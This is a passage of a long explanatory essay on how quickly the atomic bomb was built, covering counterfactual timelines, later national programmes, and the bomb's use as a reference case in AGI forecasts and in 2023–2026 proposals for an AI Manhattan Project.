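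No government had a war budget in 1935, but the early research did not need one. If physicists had found fission that year and had learned by September 1939 what they actually knew in June 1942, a country could have approved full-scale plants when war broke out. Working as fast as the United States actually did, it would have had a bomb in about October 1942. Only the United States could have safely spent that much, and it was at peace. Pearson adds that fear of nuclear weapons could have prevented the war and let the Nazi regime survive, or started the war sooner, with each side trying to bomb the other's nuclear sites.

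### If the United States had committed itself in 1939 or 1940

By August 1942, the US programme had discovered plutonium, found suitable graphite and adopted the idea of a fast-neutron bomb. It had spent $15 million by then and spent about $1.74 billion over the next three years, so these advances came with less than 1 percent of the total spending. This early work cost so little that small sums could have brought some of it forward.

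The centrifuge is an example. Jesse Beams of the University of Virginia received $6,353.57 from the Navy for his first year's work on it, according to UVA Magazine's *One professor put UVA in the race for the A-bomb* (2020). He then lost time because he could not get uranium hexafluoride.

Other steps had to wait for something that money could not buy directly:

| Step | Date | What it waited for | Could early money have advanced it? |
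|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring how strongly graphite absorbs neutrons | Spring 1940 | A few thousand dollars for graphite | Yes, by several months |
| Identifying plutonium | February 1941 | The discovery of neptunium, and a cyclotron | Perhaps a little |
| Making a fast-neutron bomb the American goal | Autumn 1941 | Someone to do the calculation, or to pass on the British papers | Not by itself |
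| First chain reaction | December 1942 | Tons of pure graphite and uranium | Yes, perhaps by a year |
| Confirming the plutonium-240 problem | Spring 1944 | Plutonium from a working reactor | Only by building a reactor sooner |
| Discovering xenon poisoning | September 1944 | A reactor running at high power | Only by building a large reactor sooner |

The last three steps had to happen in order. More money could have shortened the work before each one, but nobody could measure reactor-made plutonium until a reactor had produced some.

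A large budget in 1939 would also have gone mostly to reactors, which would have helped with plutonium but would not have sped up the uranium-235 bomb.

A more promising date is mid-1940, two years before Roosevelt approved full-scale plants, if the United States had received the Frisch–Peierls memorandum and acted on it. Part of those two years would have been spent on research that was already complete by 1942, so the bomb might have come about a year sooner. On these assumptions, a bomb seems plausible in 1944 but not in 1942.

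An earlier letter to Roosevelt would not have been enough to shorten the interval. Wellerstein told Grace that the timetable would hardly have changed even if Einstein's letter and the Uranium Committee had never existed. He thought another part of the government, perhaps the Naval Research Laboratory, would have set up something similar, and that the turning point was the British report. He called this speculative and acknowledged that the committee may have involved scientists who would otherwise have gone into other war work.

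### If the centrifuge had worked

The US programme gave up the centrifuge during the war, though it later became the most efficient way to enrich uranium. *Zippe's Centrifuges* (Wellerstein, 2012) describes a study by Scott Kemp, a nuclear security specialist, who argues that the centrifuge was feasible all along. Max Steenbeck and Gernot Zippe, a German and an Austrian held prisoner by the Soviet Union, solved its mechanical problems in the early 1950s with a few changes, all using engineering older than the Manhattan Project.

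Wellerstein sees a weakness here in the strategy of trying everything. The programme backed several separation methods but usually gave each one to one laboratory under one eminent scientist, so if Beams chose the wrong design, nobody else was working on a better one. Ord similarly thinks the American and Soviet teams settled on a basic design too soon and then made only small changes.

The managers had good reasons to drop the centrifuge at the time. According to the Department of Energy's *Centrifuges*, the planners at first thought that 6,000 machines could produce 100 grams of uranium-235 a day. The manufacturer, Westinghouse, offered 1,000 machines a month, starting six months after an order. But by the autumn of 1942 Beams's centrifuge achieved only 60 percent of the separation theory predicted, and the planners thought they might need 25,000 machines. Westinghouse's full-scale model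 also shook badly, and its motors, shafts and bearings kept failing.

These figures allow a rough calculation. At 100 grams a day, a plant would take 17 months to make the uranium-235 for the Hiroshima bomb. Suppose the government had ordered the machines in January 1942 and started the plant when the last one arrived:

- With 6,000 machines: 12 months for delivery + 17 months of production = June 1944
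- With 25,000 machines: 31 months for delivery + 17 months of production = January 1946

A centrifuge that worked as well as its designers hoped could have produced enough enriched uranium for a bomb more than a year earlier, but one that performed like Beams's would not have done so before the war ended, even if it never broke down.

The centrifuge did improve after 1942. Reed found in *Centrifugation and the Manhattan Project* that by early 1944 a full-scale prototype had run at nearly production speed and pilot units had come close to the enrichment theory predicted. But the electromagnetic plant was already operating. Groves told Conant on 19 January 1944 that extending the centrifuge work was not justified.

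Kemp's later statements seem to weaken the case for a wartime centrifuge. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, he said that the tools needed to build one were state of the art in the 1950s, and Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, dates the basic modern machine to the 1960s. When Zippe rebuilt his design at Virginia in the late 1950s, American officials marvelled at its simplicity, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Isotope Separation Methods* (2014). But a design that is simple to copy can still take years to find. The machine's components were old enough that someone could have built it in 1943, but this doesn't show that a second or third laboratory would have thought of it in time.

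Los Alamos did not settle the design of the uranium bomb until February 1945, so an earlier supply of uranium-235 would have saved six months at most unless the laboratory had also finished the design sooner. A cheap centrifuge might have mattered more to other countries. Kemp told UVA Magazine that if Beams had succeeded, "there might have been considerably more nuclear proliferation starting in 1945".

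### If Los Alamos had known sooner about plutonium-240

Ord suggests that if the programme's leaders had known from the start that a gun-type bomb would not work with reactor-made plutonium, they might have abandoned plutonium altogether, because implosion looked so difficult. They discovered the problem only in 1944, when Hanford was nearly complete.

This is possible, but Seaborg had warned of the problem, and Groves often funded several uncertain methods at once. With an early warning, he could instead have assigned more people to implosion in 1943. Giving up plutonium would also have had little effect on the date of the first bomb, since the uranium bomb was ready three weeks after Trinity. It would have had a much larger effect on the number of bombs, because without Hanford the United States would have had one in August 1945 and perhaps one or two more by the end of the year.

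### The bombs built after 1945

Later programmes are the best available evidence of how long building a bomb takes without a world war. Gordin puts the Manhattan Project at three and a half years and notes that no country has built a bomb faster. The table counts from when each government committed to building a bomb.

| Country | Commitment | First test | Interval | Help from outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
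| United States | June 1942 | July 1945 | 3 years 1 month | British analysis and scientists |
| Soviet Union | August 1945 | August 1949 | 4 years | Stolen American designs; captured uranium |
| Britain | January 1947 | October 1952 | 5 years 9 months | Its own scientists' experience at Los Alamos |
| France | December 1954 | February 1960 | 5 years 2 months | Experience from the wartime team in Canada |
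| China | January 1955 | October 1964 | 9 years 9 months | Soviet assistance, later withdrawn |

Some of these starting dates are debatable. The Soviet Union had run a small laboratory since 1943, and counting from then adds two and a half years. French governments prepared for a bomb for several years before they ordered a test.

The governments behind all four later programmes knew that a bomb would work. Ord calls this "just a single bit of information", but says it was valuable because nobody had known within a factor of ten how much a bomb would cost. He compares the position before Hiroshima to an auction in which every bidder pays and the losers get nothing. Afterwards, a government knew that it would get a bomb if it spent enough, and Stalin expanded his programme at once.

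Only the Soviet Union had detailed stolen designs. Ord reports estimates that spying saved it one to two years. The higher figure comes from Rhodes, who reasons that the Soviets learned of the plutonium route in March 1943 and would otherwise have learned of it in August 1945. By these estimates, the Soviet interval would have been five or six years without spying, about the same as Britain's and France's. Even official publications helped the Soviets. The first release of Smyth's report had a sentence about reactor poisoning that the second left out, and Soviet readers noticed the omission when they compared the two.

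The effect of spending is harder to isolate. Stalin imposed hardship on civilians and also took factories from occupied countries, as Gordin notes. China was the poorest of the four and took the longest, but it also lost its foreign help partway through. The four countries differed in wealth, urgency and outside help, so we cannot tell from comparing them how many years each factor added or saved.

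### A date without the war

Suppose Hahn and Strassmann had found barium in December 1938 but no war had followed. Suppose also that physicists had kept publishing, the great powers had remained rivals, and none had run a crash programme.

Some government would first have had to decide to build a bomb. The United States took three and a half years to approve full-scale plants, even with a war on and the British analysis available. In peacetime, power reactors would probably have come first and would have drawn attention to plutonium. Between 1943 and 1950 seems a reasonable estimate for the decision.

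The work itself would then have taken perhaps five to ten years. Britain, France and China took between five and ten, and in September 1945 Groves gave the Soviet Union seven to ten years at what he called a normal peacetime pace. Together these assumptions give:

- Earliest: 1943 + 5 years = 1948
- Latest: 1950 + 10 years = 1960

A peacetime bomb would therefore have arrived about 9 to 22 years after the discovery of fission. Nine years is optimistic, because Britain and France needed more than five years even though they knew a bomb would work. The bomb could also have taken longer than 22 years if governments had kept deciding that it was not worth the money. Both figures assume that the Cold War is a fair guide to peacetime, but it gave governments stronger reasons to hurry than they might have had in a calmer world.

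### Why the causes cannot be given percentages

The time needed to build the bomb depended on the amount of work divided by how fast people got through it. Nature and existing knowledge determined the amount of work, and effort determined the pace. We therefore can't attribute, for example, 60 percent of how quickly the bomb was built to the physics and 40 percent to the war, as we could if each had saved a fixed number of years.

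In an invented example, a bomb takes 30 years with difficult physics and ordinary effort. Easier physics halves the work, and a crash programme triples the pace:

| | Ordinary effort | Crash programme |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult physics | 30 years | 10 years |
| Easier physics | 15 years | 5 years |

The physics and the crash programme together save 25 years, but the share credited to each depends on which is counted first. If one counts the physics first, it saves 15 of those years, or 60 percent. If one counts the crash programme first, it saves 20, which leaves 5 for the physics, or 20 percent.

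As Ord points out, the cost of the bomb similarly depended on the critical mass multiplied by the amount of plant needed to separate a given quantity of uranium. Nature fixed the critical mass, while the choice of method and the engineers' skill affected how much plant was needed. If either the critical mass or the plant needed for a given quantity of uranium had been a thousand times larger, the bomb could not have been built during the war, however favourable the other was.

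## The bomb as a reference case in AGI forecasts

Some AGI forecasters count the atomic bomb as one example of how long an ambitious technology takes to develop. Others cite Fermi's doubts as a warning that experts can misjudge how near a technology is, or cite the bomb as proof that a technology can arrive suddenly. These uses rely on different facts about the bomb, so each needs its own assessment.

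### A rule for forecasting from past failures

Tom Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021) asks what someone who knew almost nothing about AI should believe about AGI. Davidson imagines a person who went into isolation in 1956, when the field began, and who learns each year only how many people are working on AI, how much computing power they use and whether they have succeeded. His definition of AGI also requires that it cost no more than a human doing the same work.

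He started from a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace used to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. The rule treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. After n straight failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is 1 ÷ (n + 2). After 64 years without AGI, the rule gives a 1 in 66 chance of AGI in the next year and a 20 percent chance by the end of 2036. But the rule would also have given the founders of AI a 50 percent chance of success in their first year and 91 percent within ten years, which is far too high for such an ambitious project.

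Davidson's version lets the forecaster start lower:

Chance of success next year = 1 ÷ (N + n ÷ v)

Here 1/N is the chance in the first year, n is the number of failed years so far, and v is the number of "virtual successes", which determines how quickly failures lower the estimate. If the first-year chance is 1 in 100, 50 failures reduce it to 1 in 150 when v is 1, but to 1 in 600 when v is 0.1. Davidson thought the second reduction was much too large, since 50 failures are not surprising if the chance is 1 in 100 a year. He mostly used a v of 1.

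With a first-year chance of 1 in 100 and one virtual success, the chance of failing is 99/100 in the first year, 100/101 in the second and so on. When these are multiplied together, nearly everything cancels:

- No success by year seven: 99/100 × 100/101 × … × 105/106 = 99/106, or 93 percent
- No success by year twelve: 99/100 × 100/101 × … × 110/111 = 99/111, or 89 percent

The chance of success is therefore about 7 percent by year seven, 11 percent by year twelve and 50 percent by year 99. The bomb arrived in the seventh year after the discovery of fission and the twelfth after Szilard's idea, so by this rule it came early, but not astonishingly early.

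The bomb also shows that the rule ignores evidence about how close a technology is. Someone who applied it from December 1938 would have counted six years without a bomb by the end of 1944 and put the chance for the seventh year at 1 in 106, slightly lower than at the start. By then, Groves had working plants and expected a uranium bomb on 1 August 1945. Davidson lists this omission among the weaknesses of his method, and he meant the result as a starting point for forecasters to adjust. With the same inputs, the yearly chance of AGI fell from 1 in 164 at the end of 2020 to 1 in 169 at the end of 2025, although AI systems improved greatly in those years.

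### How much one fast project should count

The first-year chance affects the forecast more than any other input. To choose it, Davidson looked at several reference classes, or sets of comparable past cases. He thought the most relevant class was ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to develop. He listed 11 examples, with a median completion time of 75 years. He derived a conservative first-year chance of 1 in 300 and an optimistic one of 1 in 50 from this class.

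His other reference classes gave similar values. Mathematicians solve about 1 in 170 notable open conjectures each year, though he doubted that proving a theorem is much like building AGI. Technologies that transform work and society are rare enough to suggest a chance below 1 in 130. He settled on a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, with 1 in 300 as his best guess, and called all the arguments for it "fairly weak".

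The table shows what different chances of success in the first year imply, with one virtual success. The last column gives Davidson's figures, counting from 1956 and assuming no AGI by the end of 2020.

| First-year chance | Success by year seven | Success by year twelve | AGI by the end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 13% | 20% | 12% |
| 1 in 100 | 7% | 11% | 8.9% |
| 1 in 300 | 2% | 4% | 4.2% |
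| 1 in 1,000 | 0.7% | 1.2% | 1.5% |

The bomb's contribution to such a class depends on when one starts counting. In 1933 Szilard was almost alone, so no serious field was trying to build a bomb. In 1939 a field existed, but American researchers were mostly trying to build reactors. Under a strict reading of Davidson's class, the count might start as late as 1941 or 1942.

It depends even more on which failures one includes. A crude way to estimate a yearly rate is to divide the number of successes by the total years of effort. The next table does this for the bomb alone and then adds projects that have run for 70 years without success. Fusion power, which physicists have pursued since the early 1950s, is roughly such a project.

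| Start of the bomb project | Bomb alone | With one unfinished project | With five unfinished projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1933 (12 years) | 1 in 12 | 1 in 82 | 1 in 362 |
| 1938 (7 years) | 1 in 7 | 1 in 77 | 1 in 357 |
| 1942 (3 years) | 1 in 3 | 1 in 73 | 1 in 353 |

Used alone, the bomb gives rates that differ by a factor of four depending on the start date, but the start date hardly matters if the reference class includes even one long failure. Davidson acknowledged that his list contained only successful fields and tried to correct for this in his conservative estimate, but nobody has a complete list of the ambitious projects that failed.

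Counting calendar years also ignores changes in effort. Total spending on the bomb doubled almost seven times between August 1942 and August 1945, so those three years included far more work than the three before them. Davidson therefore also defined a trial as a 1 percent increase in the total years of research on AI, or in the computing power used for the largest training run. Because he expected both to grow quickly, his central estimate for AGI by 2036 rose from 4 percent to 8 percent with the research measure and to 15 percent with the computing measure. Combining the calendar, research and computing measures, and allowing a 10 percent chance that AGI is impossible, he estimated about 8 percent by 2036 and 20 percent by 2100. He considered anything from 1 to 18 percent by 2036 plausible.

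*Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a summary by the research group Epoch AI, points out that the conclusion depends heavily on the choice of reference classes. One reader of the summary went too far in calling the method useless on the grounds that AI research has no clear first trial whose chance of success could tell us anything about later ones. Davidson chose the first-year chance by asking how likely success was over several decades, so it is mainly a way of stating how long such projects take.

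The assumption of a constant chance is a more serious problem. It was plainly false for the bomb, since the chance was zero in 1940, when nobody had enough fissile material, and high by the summer of 1945. Davidson tested models in which researchers must complete several steps in order. These models gave much lower chances at first, but after a few decades their estimates were within a factor of two of his simpler model's. The estimates were this close because the models contained no information about how many steps remained, which is what someone comparing AGI with the bomb most needs to know.

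### Fermi's ten percent as a warning

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, has used Fermi's ten percent estimate for more than a decade. In *Being Half-Rational About Pascal’s Wager is Even Worse* (2013), he argues that the estimate was too low and rejects the obvious lesson, that people should act on small chances of disaster. He writes that a chain reaction was "the default projection from what was already known", and that finding it impossible would have meant discovering some new fact about physics. He suspects that Fermi was playing the part of the sceptical senior scientist, and would have said one percent if he had foreseen Rabi's reply. But he admits that this may be unkind and that Fermi may have made a proper estimate.

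The same post criticises forecasting from reference classes. Someone in 1939 could have put chain reactions in a class of "amazing new energy sources", most of which come to nothing, and given them a tiny probability of working. Yudkowsky would have looked at the physics instead. This is a fair objection to treating a result like Davidson's as a final estimate, which Davidson did not intend.

Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) argues more broadly that important technologies often still seem decades away five years before they arrive, even to some of the scientists closest to them. He cites Wilbur Wright, who told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before they achieved it. He also cites Fermi, who in 1939 was 90 percent confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he built the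 first reactor.

The three years are misleading because Fermi gave his estimate weeks before anyone detected neutrons from fission, and by that spring he was testing uranium for a chain reaction himself. If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, describes Fermi as a sceptic almost until the first reactor ran. If so, he did much of the work that led to the reactor while he was still sceptical.

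Readers of the 2013 post defended the estimate itself. Their best argument is that releasing neutrons is not enough, since uranium-238 and thorium also release neutrons when they split but cannot sustain a chain reaction. Uranium-235 is the only isotope found in quantity in nature that can, and it survives because its half-life is about 700 million years. The next most stable isotope of this kind, uranium-233, has a half-life about 4,400 times shorter. If uranium-235 had decayed that quickly, the ore would contain none, and Fermi would have been right for practical purposes. So a chain reaction could have been out of reach under the same laws of physics if a few quantities, some of which nobody had measured in January 1939, had been less favourable.

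Some defenders also argue that if a chain reaction were possible, one would already have blown up the Earth, which is close to Frisch's remark about uranium deposits. If Anyone Builds It correctly replies on its site that engineers can arrange atoms in ways that nature does not. It adds that people can always find plausible arguments against true claims. But Szilard's expectation that beryllium would sustain a chain reaction shows that they can also find plausible arguments for false ones.

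Fermi's estimate of 10 percent was probably too low for the release of neutrons, because physicists knew that the fragments of a uranium nucleus would have too many neutrons to be stable. It was more reasonable for a working chain reaction, which also depended on how many neutrons the uranium and moderator would absorb. The outcome can't show whether the estimate was too low, since one in ten events with a 10 percent chance should happen. The story is also weak evidence about experts in general, because the wartime planners who came after Fermi mostly expected the bomb too soon.

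Fermi's doubts did little harm because physicists could test them in a single afternoon. Nobody has proposed a comparably quick experiment to show whether AGI is near.

### A jump in explosive power

In 1940 nobody had made an explosive twice as powerful as TNT by weight. By 1945 the best was 4,500 times as powerful, and by 1960 it was 5 million times, according to Grace's *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (2015). Her research group, AI Impacts, measures such jumps by how many years the earlier trend would have taken to make the same progress. *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* (AI Impacts, 2014) puts the jump from nuclear weapons at about 7,000 years.

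Jumps of this kind are unusual but not unique. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) covers 37 technological trends and reports ten events that each clearly contributed more than a century of progress at the previous rate. The study was a search for such events, so its findings probably overstate how common they are.

The size of the jump also depends on the measure. The group found no clear improvement in explosive power per dollar, though the evidence is weak. This may be because people care a great deal about cost and had already found many small ways to reduce it, a possibility discussed in AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*. The choice of measure matters for AGI because Davidson's definition requires a system to cost no more than a human worker. A system could become far more capable in one step and still be too expensive to meet that definition.

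The jump in power had a physical cause. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* argues that physics offers only a few ways to store energy, with a huge gap between chemical and nuclear energy. It also argues that the case for a sudden jump is much stronger for nuclear weapons than for any other technology. The critical mass may also have prevented gradual progress, because below it there is no explosive chain reaction. AI has no obvious counterpart to the energy gap, so the bomb is poor evidence that AI will make a similar jump.

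The bomb also seemed more sudden to the public than to the people building it. Nearly everyone learned of it on 6 August 1945, but Groves had been forecasting its date for years. People with access to a project can have several years' warning of even an enormous jump in a technology's performance.

Grace points out that AI is usually compared to a different jump, when k in a nuclear pile rises above 1 and the reaction begins to grow. In the AI version, each improvement helps AI systems make further improvements, and progress takes off once each improvement leads to more than one other of similar size.

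An equation that Davidson uses for another purpose shows what this would require:

Rate of progress = δ × L × A^φ

A is the level of AI technology, L is the number of researchers, δ is a constant, and φ describes how past progress affects later research. Davidson assumes that φ is less than 1, because during the twentieth century the number of researchers grew exponentially while technology improved at a roughly constant percentage rate. With φ below 1, percentage growth slows as A rises if L stays the same. But if AI systems do the research and their effective number rises in proportion to A, percentage growth depends on A^φ. It speeds up if φ is positive, stays constant if φ is 0, and slows if φ is negative.

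The threshold is therefore at φ = 0, and we cannot tell which side AI research is on just from knowing that φ is below 1. Even if φ were positive, shortages of computing power or experimental data could slow progress. The physics of uranium can illustrate such a threshold, but it is not evidence that AI research has one or is near it.

### Does AGI in 2026 resemble 1933, 1939 or 1942?

The bomb's history suggests three rough positions that AGI research could be in:

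| Year | Nuclear physics | The equivalent for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 1933 | An idea for a chain reaction, but no known reaction to drive it | Researchers know the goal but lack a method that can reach it |
| 1939 | Fission discovered, but the most important quantities unmeasured | They have a suitable method but cannot say how much more it needs |
| 1942 | Several promising routes, but no production plants | They know roughly what to build and mainly need money and engineering |

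The case for comparing AI today to the bomb project in 1942 is that larger training runs have kept producing more capable systems, and companies are building data centres on an industrial scale for still larger runs. AI systems also do a growing share of the programming and research used to build their successors. On this view, many engineering problems remain, as they did at Oak Ridge in 1943, but AGI needs no further discovery as fundamental as fission.

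Even so, nobody knows how much computing power would be enough. Davidson considered three biological comparisons. One sets only a minimum, the computation needed to run a human brain for two weeks. Under another, AGI has an even chance of having arrived by the time the largest training run matches the computation in one person's brain up to the age of 30. Under the third, it has the same chance by the time the largest run matches the computation in the nervous systems of all animals over the course of evolution. The lifetime and evolutionary amounts differ by far more than the factor of ten that horrified Groves. In 1942 physicists could also use theory to identify which measurements would narrow their estimate. AGI has no equivalent theory, so the position looks more like 1939, even if scale turns out to be enough.

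Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, argues that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, lack something more basic and will not lead to human-level intelligence. He thinks machines will need to learn how the physical world works and plan their actions in it. If he is right, AGI research is closer to where nuclear physics was in 1933, five years before the discovery of fission. Steady progress on current systems would not prove him wrong, because the laboratories that studied uranium between 1934 and 1938 also made steady progress, mostly by adding detail to a mistaken interpretation of their results.

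That episode can also support the opposite view. Fermi's group was splitting uranium for years before anyone recognised it, and AI researchers could likewise already have the essential method without knowing that it is sufficient. In 1938 physicists could not have said how many more discoveries they needed to build a bomb.

Forecasts in 2026 reflect this disagreement. Some researchers and company leaders expect AGI within a few years, while others expect it around the middle of the century or later. Copying the bomb's schedule from October 2026 would give much earlier and more precise dates:

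- If AGI is at the equivalent of September 1942: August 2029
- If it is at the equivalent of December 1938: May 2033
- If it is at the equivalent of September 1933: August 2038

Even if AGI still needs a fundamental discovery, the bomb's schedule gives a date within 12 years. Most of the optimism therefore comes from assuming that AGI will follow that schedule at all, including a discovery as timely as fission and a government willing to pay for several methods at once. Ord advises against using the case this way. He notes that AI is not being developed on the brink of total war, and that companies and open academic research may play a larger part. He suggests reading the bomb's history as "a detailed account of another traveller's journey in a nearby land", not as a map.

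Of the three years, 1939 seems the closest match to the current state of AI. AI researchers have a method that produces striking results, but they can't calculate what it would take to reach AGI, or be sure that the method can reach it. The main difference is that companies are already spending heavily on AI, while no government spent heavily on uranium until 1942.

### AGI has no Trinity test

Physicists could tell when they had succeeded. In December 1942 the neutrons in the Chicago pile kept multiplying without an outside source, and in July 1945 nobody at the Trinity site could doubt that the bomb had worked.

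Researchers have not agreed on any such test for AGI. Davidson's definition covers virtually every cognitive task and limits cost, while other definitions omit that limit or cover fewer tasks. A system may outperform specialists in difficult exams and still be unreliable at an ordinary office job. Davidson also admits that his method would give much the same forecast for a slightly easier or harder version of AGI, because the judgements behind the method are too rough to reflect the difference.

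Two people could agree about everything an AI system can do and still date the arrival of AGI years apart. That affects the evidence as well as the forecast, because apart from the amount of effort, Davidson's rule uses only one fact about AI, which is that nobody has built AGI yet. For the bomb, the equivalent fact was true until 5:30 a.m. on 16 July 1945, when the first one was tested.

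## Calls for a Manhattan Project for AI, 2023–2026

People were calling for new Manhattan Projects long before anyone wanted one for AI. Wellerstein found that such calls were rare during the Cold War and became more common after the Soviet Union fell. By 2013 people wanted a Manhattan Project for cancer, solar power, cybersecurity and nutritional supplements. They usually meant little more than a big government investment.

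People have invoked the Manhattan Project for very different aims in AI. In May 2023 the economist Samuel Hammond called in *Politico* for a Manhattan Project to make AI safe. Since 2024 others have proposed one to build AGI before China does, and in 2025 the US government compared its plan to apply AI to scientific research to the Manhattan Project. The plan to build AGI is the closest to the original, which aimed to develop one new technology before a rival could.

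### Aschenbrenner's forecast

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. In the essay *IV. The Project*, he predicts that the US government will have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expects the leading companies to merge their efforts more or less voluntarily, Congress to provide trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. The companies might work as contractors, much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do for the Defense Department.

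Aschenbrenner calls this mainly a forecast, but he also argues for it. He thinks private companies cannot protect their work from Chinese spies, and that no chief executive should control what may be the world's most powerful weapon. He expects competition to push some companies to neglect safety. He is not confident the government would do better, but he thinks leaving superintelligence to startups would be close to "praying for the best".

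Aschenbrenner bases his forecast partly on the history of the bomb. He says the US government acted once most scientists thought a bomb was close, and that it will do the same with AGI. But in 1941 a British report persuaded a few officials after two reviews by American scientists had failed to. He also dates the full-scale effort to December 1941, six months before Roosevelt approved full-scale plants.

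### The commission's recommendation

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended in its *2024 Report to Congress* that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. This was the first of the report's 32 recommendations, and all 12 commissioners voted for the report.

They wanted the government to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. They also wanted the secretary of defense to give AI supplies a DX rating, the highest priority for defence orders and the modern counterpart of the AAA rating that Groves used. The recommendation has no budget or deadline. It defines AGI in two ways: as AI at least as good as humans in every cognitive domain, and as AI that surpasses the sharpest human minds at every task. The second definition is much harder to meet, and a programme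 could meet the first definition years earlier.

According to a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters that the first countries to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) emphasizes the danger of espionage more and claims that China has almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI laboratory. It also warns that a national project would be hard to set up and secure.

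### The Genesis Mission

On 24 November 2025, President Trump signed *Launching the Genesis Mission*, an executive order that calls for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". Its purpose is to speed up science with AI, and it does not mention AGI. The Department of Energy, whose laboratories grew out of the Manhattan Project, is to combine its supercomputers and the government's scientific data into a platform that researchers would use to train AI models for particular sciences and to automate experiments.

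An executive order cannot provide new money, and this one makes the work conditional on funding from Congress in seven places. *Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission*, by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, reported that the department had awarded $320 million for the platform and offered another $294 million for research projects. Most of this money came from the department's regular budget.

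In July 2026 the White House announced a much larger figure in *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission*. Over 15 agencies had made commitments, and the Department of Energy had selected 278 projects. The mission's goals now included treating childhood cancer, improving the electricity grid and designing parts for nuclear weapons. Mark Skinner, writing for the research-policy group SSTI, reported that the Department of War expected to commit over $200 million in the 2026 fiscal year and over $1.3 billion in 2027.

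Some of the money for Genesis may come from cuts to other research. In its *FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, the Department of Energy's Office of Science named the mission as a primary focus while requesting $7.14 billion in total, 13 percent less than the year before.

Even if the agencies spent the whole $5 billion in a single year, their spending as a share of the economy would be only about a twenty-fifth of the Manhattan Project's at its peak. The Institute for Progress also objected that the Manhattan Project had one goal, while the Department of Energy had given Genesis 26. It advised the department to choose a few with measurable results.

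### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

In late September 2026 the heads of leading technology companies signed a White House accord promising to police themselves. Trump called it "morally binding" (Khaleej Times, *Trump names national intelligence chief*, 2026). On 4 October he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. Clayton said "the risk of not being first is high".

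The Super Intelligence Force is a task force with 120 days to write a report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the government's role. It will not be a research laboratory, according to *Who is Jay Clayton?* in the Financial Express. *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI*, in Cybernews, reports that the force's members will also review how companies report hacks and other incidents, and suggest improvements that need no new legal powers.

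So far the force looks more like the uranium committee that Roosevelt set up in 1939 than the Manhattan Project, because it has a broad subject to study and nothing to build. But in 1939 hardly anyone in the United States could afford the next experiment without government money, whereas AI companies have not waited for the government.

### How much computing power a national project could buy

In *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, written for Epoch AI, Berg and Ho (2025) estimated in two ways that a national project could train a model with about 2 × 10²⁹ arithmetic operations by the end of 2027. That is 500 times as many as the largest model at the time had needed, and roughly 10,000 times as many as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

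The first starts from a budget:

1. The government spends $244 billion a year for three years, 80 percent of it on hardware.
2. In the first year, each dollar of hardware provides 22 billion operations per second. This improves by 30 percent a year.
3. The project runs all the hardware for 100 days at 40 percent of its maximum speed, and doubles the number of operations by using less precise arithmetic.

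The result is 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations. The budget of $244 billion is 0.8 percent of US GDP, the share that all of NASA received at the height of the Apollo programme. At the Manhattan Project's peak share of about 0.4 percent, the budget would be $122 billion, and the same calculation gives about 6 × 10²⁸ operations, roughly 2,800 times the total used to train GPT-4.

Even the smaller budget is generous, because the Manhattan Project had only one peak year. The whole project cost about 0.8 percent of one year's GDP, while three years at the Apollo rate would cost three times that.

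For the second estimate, Berg and Ho extrapolated sales by Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips. They projected that hardware in the United States would soon match 27 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, enough for 3 × 10²⁹ operations in 100 days. Running it all in one place would take 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. They thought gas-fired power stations planned for 2027 could supply that much.

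An earlier Epoch AI study had expected training runs of this size by about 2030, so a national project would save two or three years. But the second estimate assumes no extra spending on hardware. The government would use most of the chips that Berg and Ho expected customers to buy anyway, at about $230 billion a year, to train one model. Berg and Ho calculate that pooling alone would give the largest project four to five times as much computing power, equal to about a year of growth.

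They list several reasons the estimate could be too high. A government might start such a project because of a war over Taiwan, which could also cut off the supply of chips. Developers also have to run smaller tests before a very large training run, and those take time. The estimate also doesn't show that this much computing power would be enough for AGI, which may need a further discovery.

### Private spending and the wartime share

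In 2026 private spending was already well above the Manhattan Project's share of the economy. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned capital spending of about $725 billion for the year, according to Tom's Hardware (2026) in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. In an economy of about $30 trillion, the comparison is:

- Manhattan Project, peak year: 0.42 percent of GDP
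- Four companies, 2026: $725 billion ÷ $30 trillion = 2.4 percent of GDP

The second share is almost six times the first. Stargate, a group of data centres for OpenAI, may be enough on its own to match the wartime peak. *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, in The New Atlantis, puts the investment committed to it at roughly $100 billion a year.

This comparison is loose, because the $725 billion includes much beyond AGI work, such as warehouses, ordinary cloud computing and buildings in other countries. Much of the AI hardware earns money by running existing products for paying customers, whereas Oak Ridge and Hanford earned nothing during the war. The four companies also compete, and they repeat much of each other's work without sharing the results. Even so, if only a sixth of their spending went towards AGI, it would match the Manhattan Project's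 peak share.

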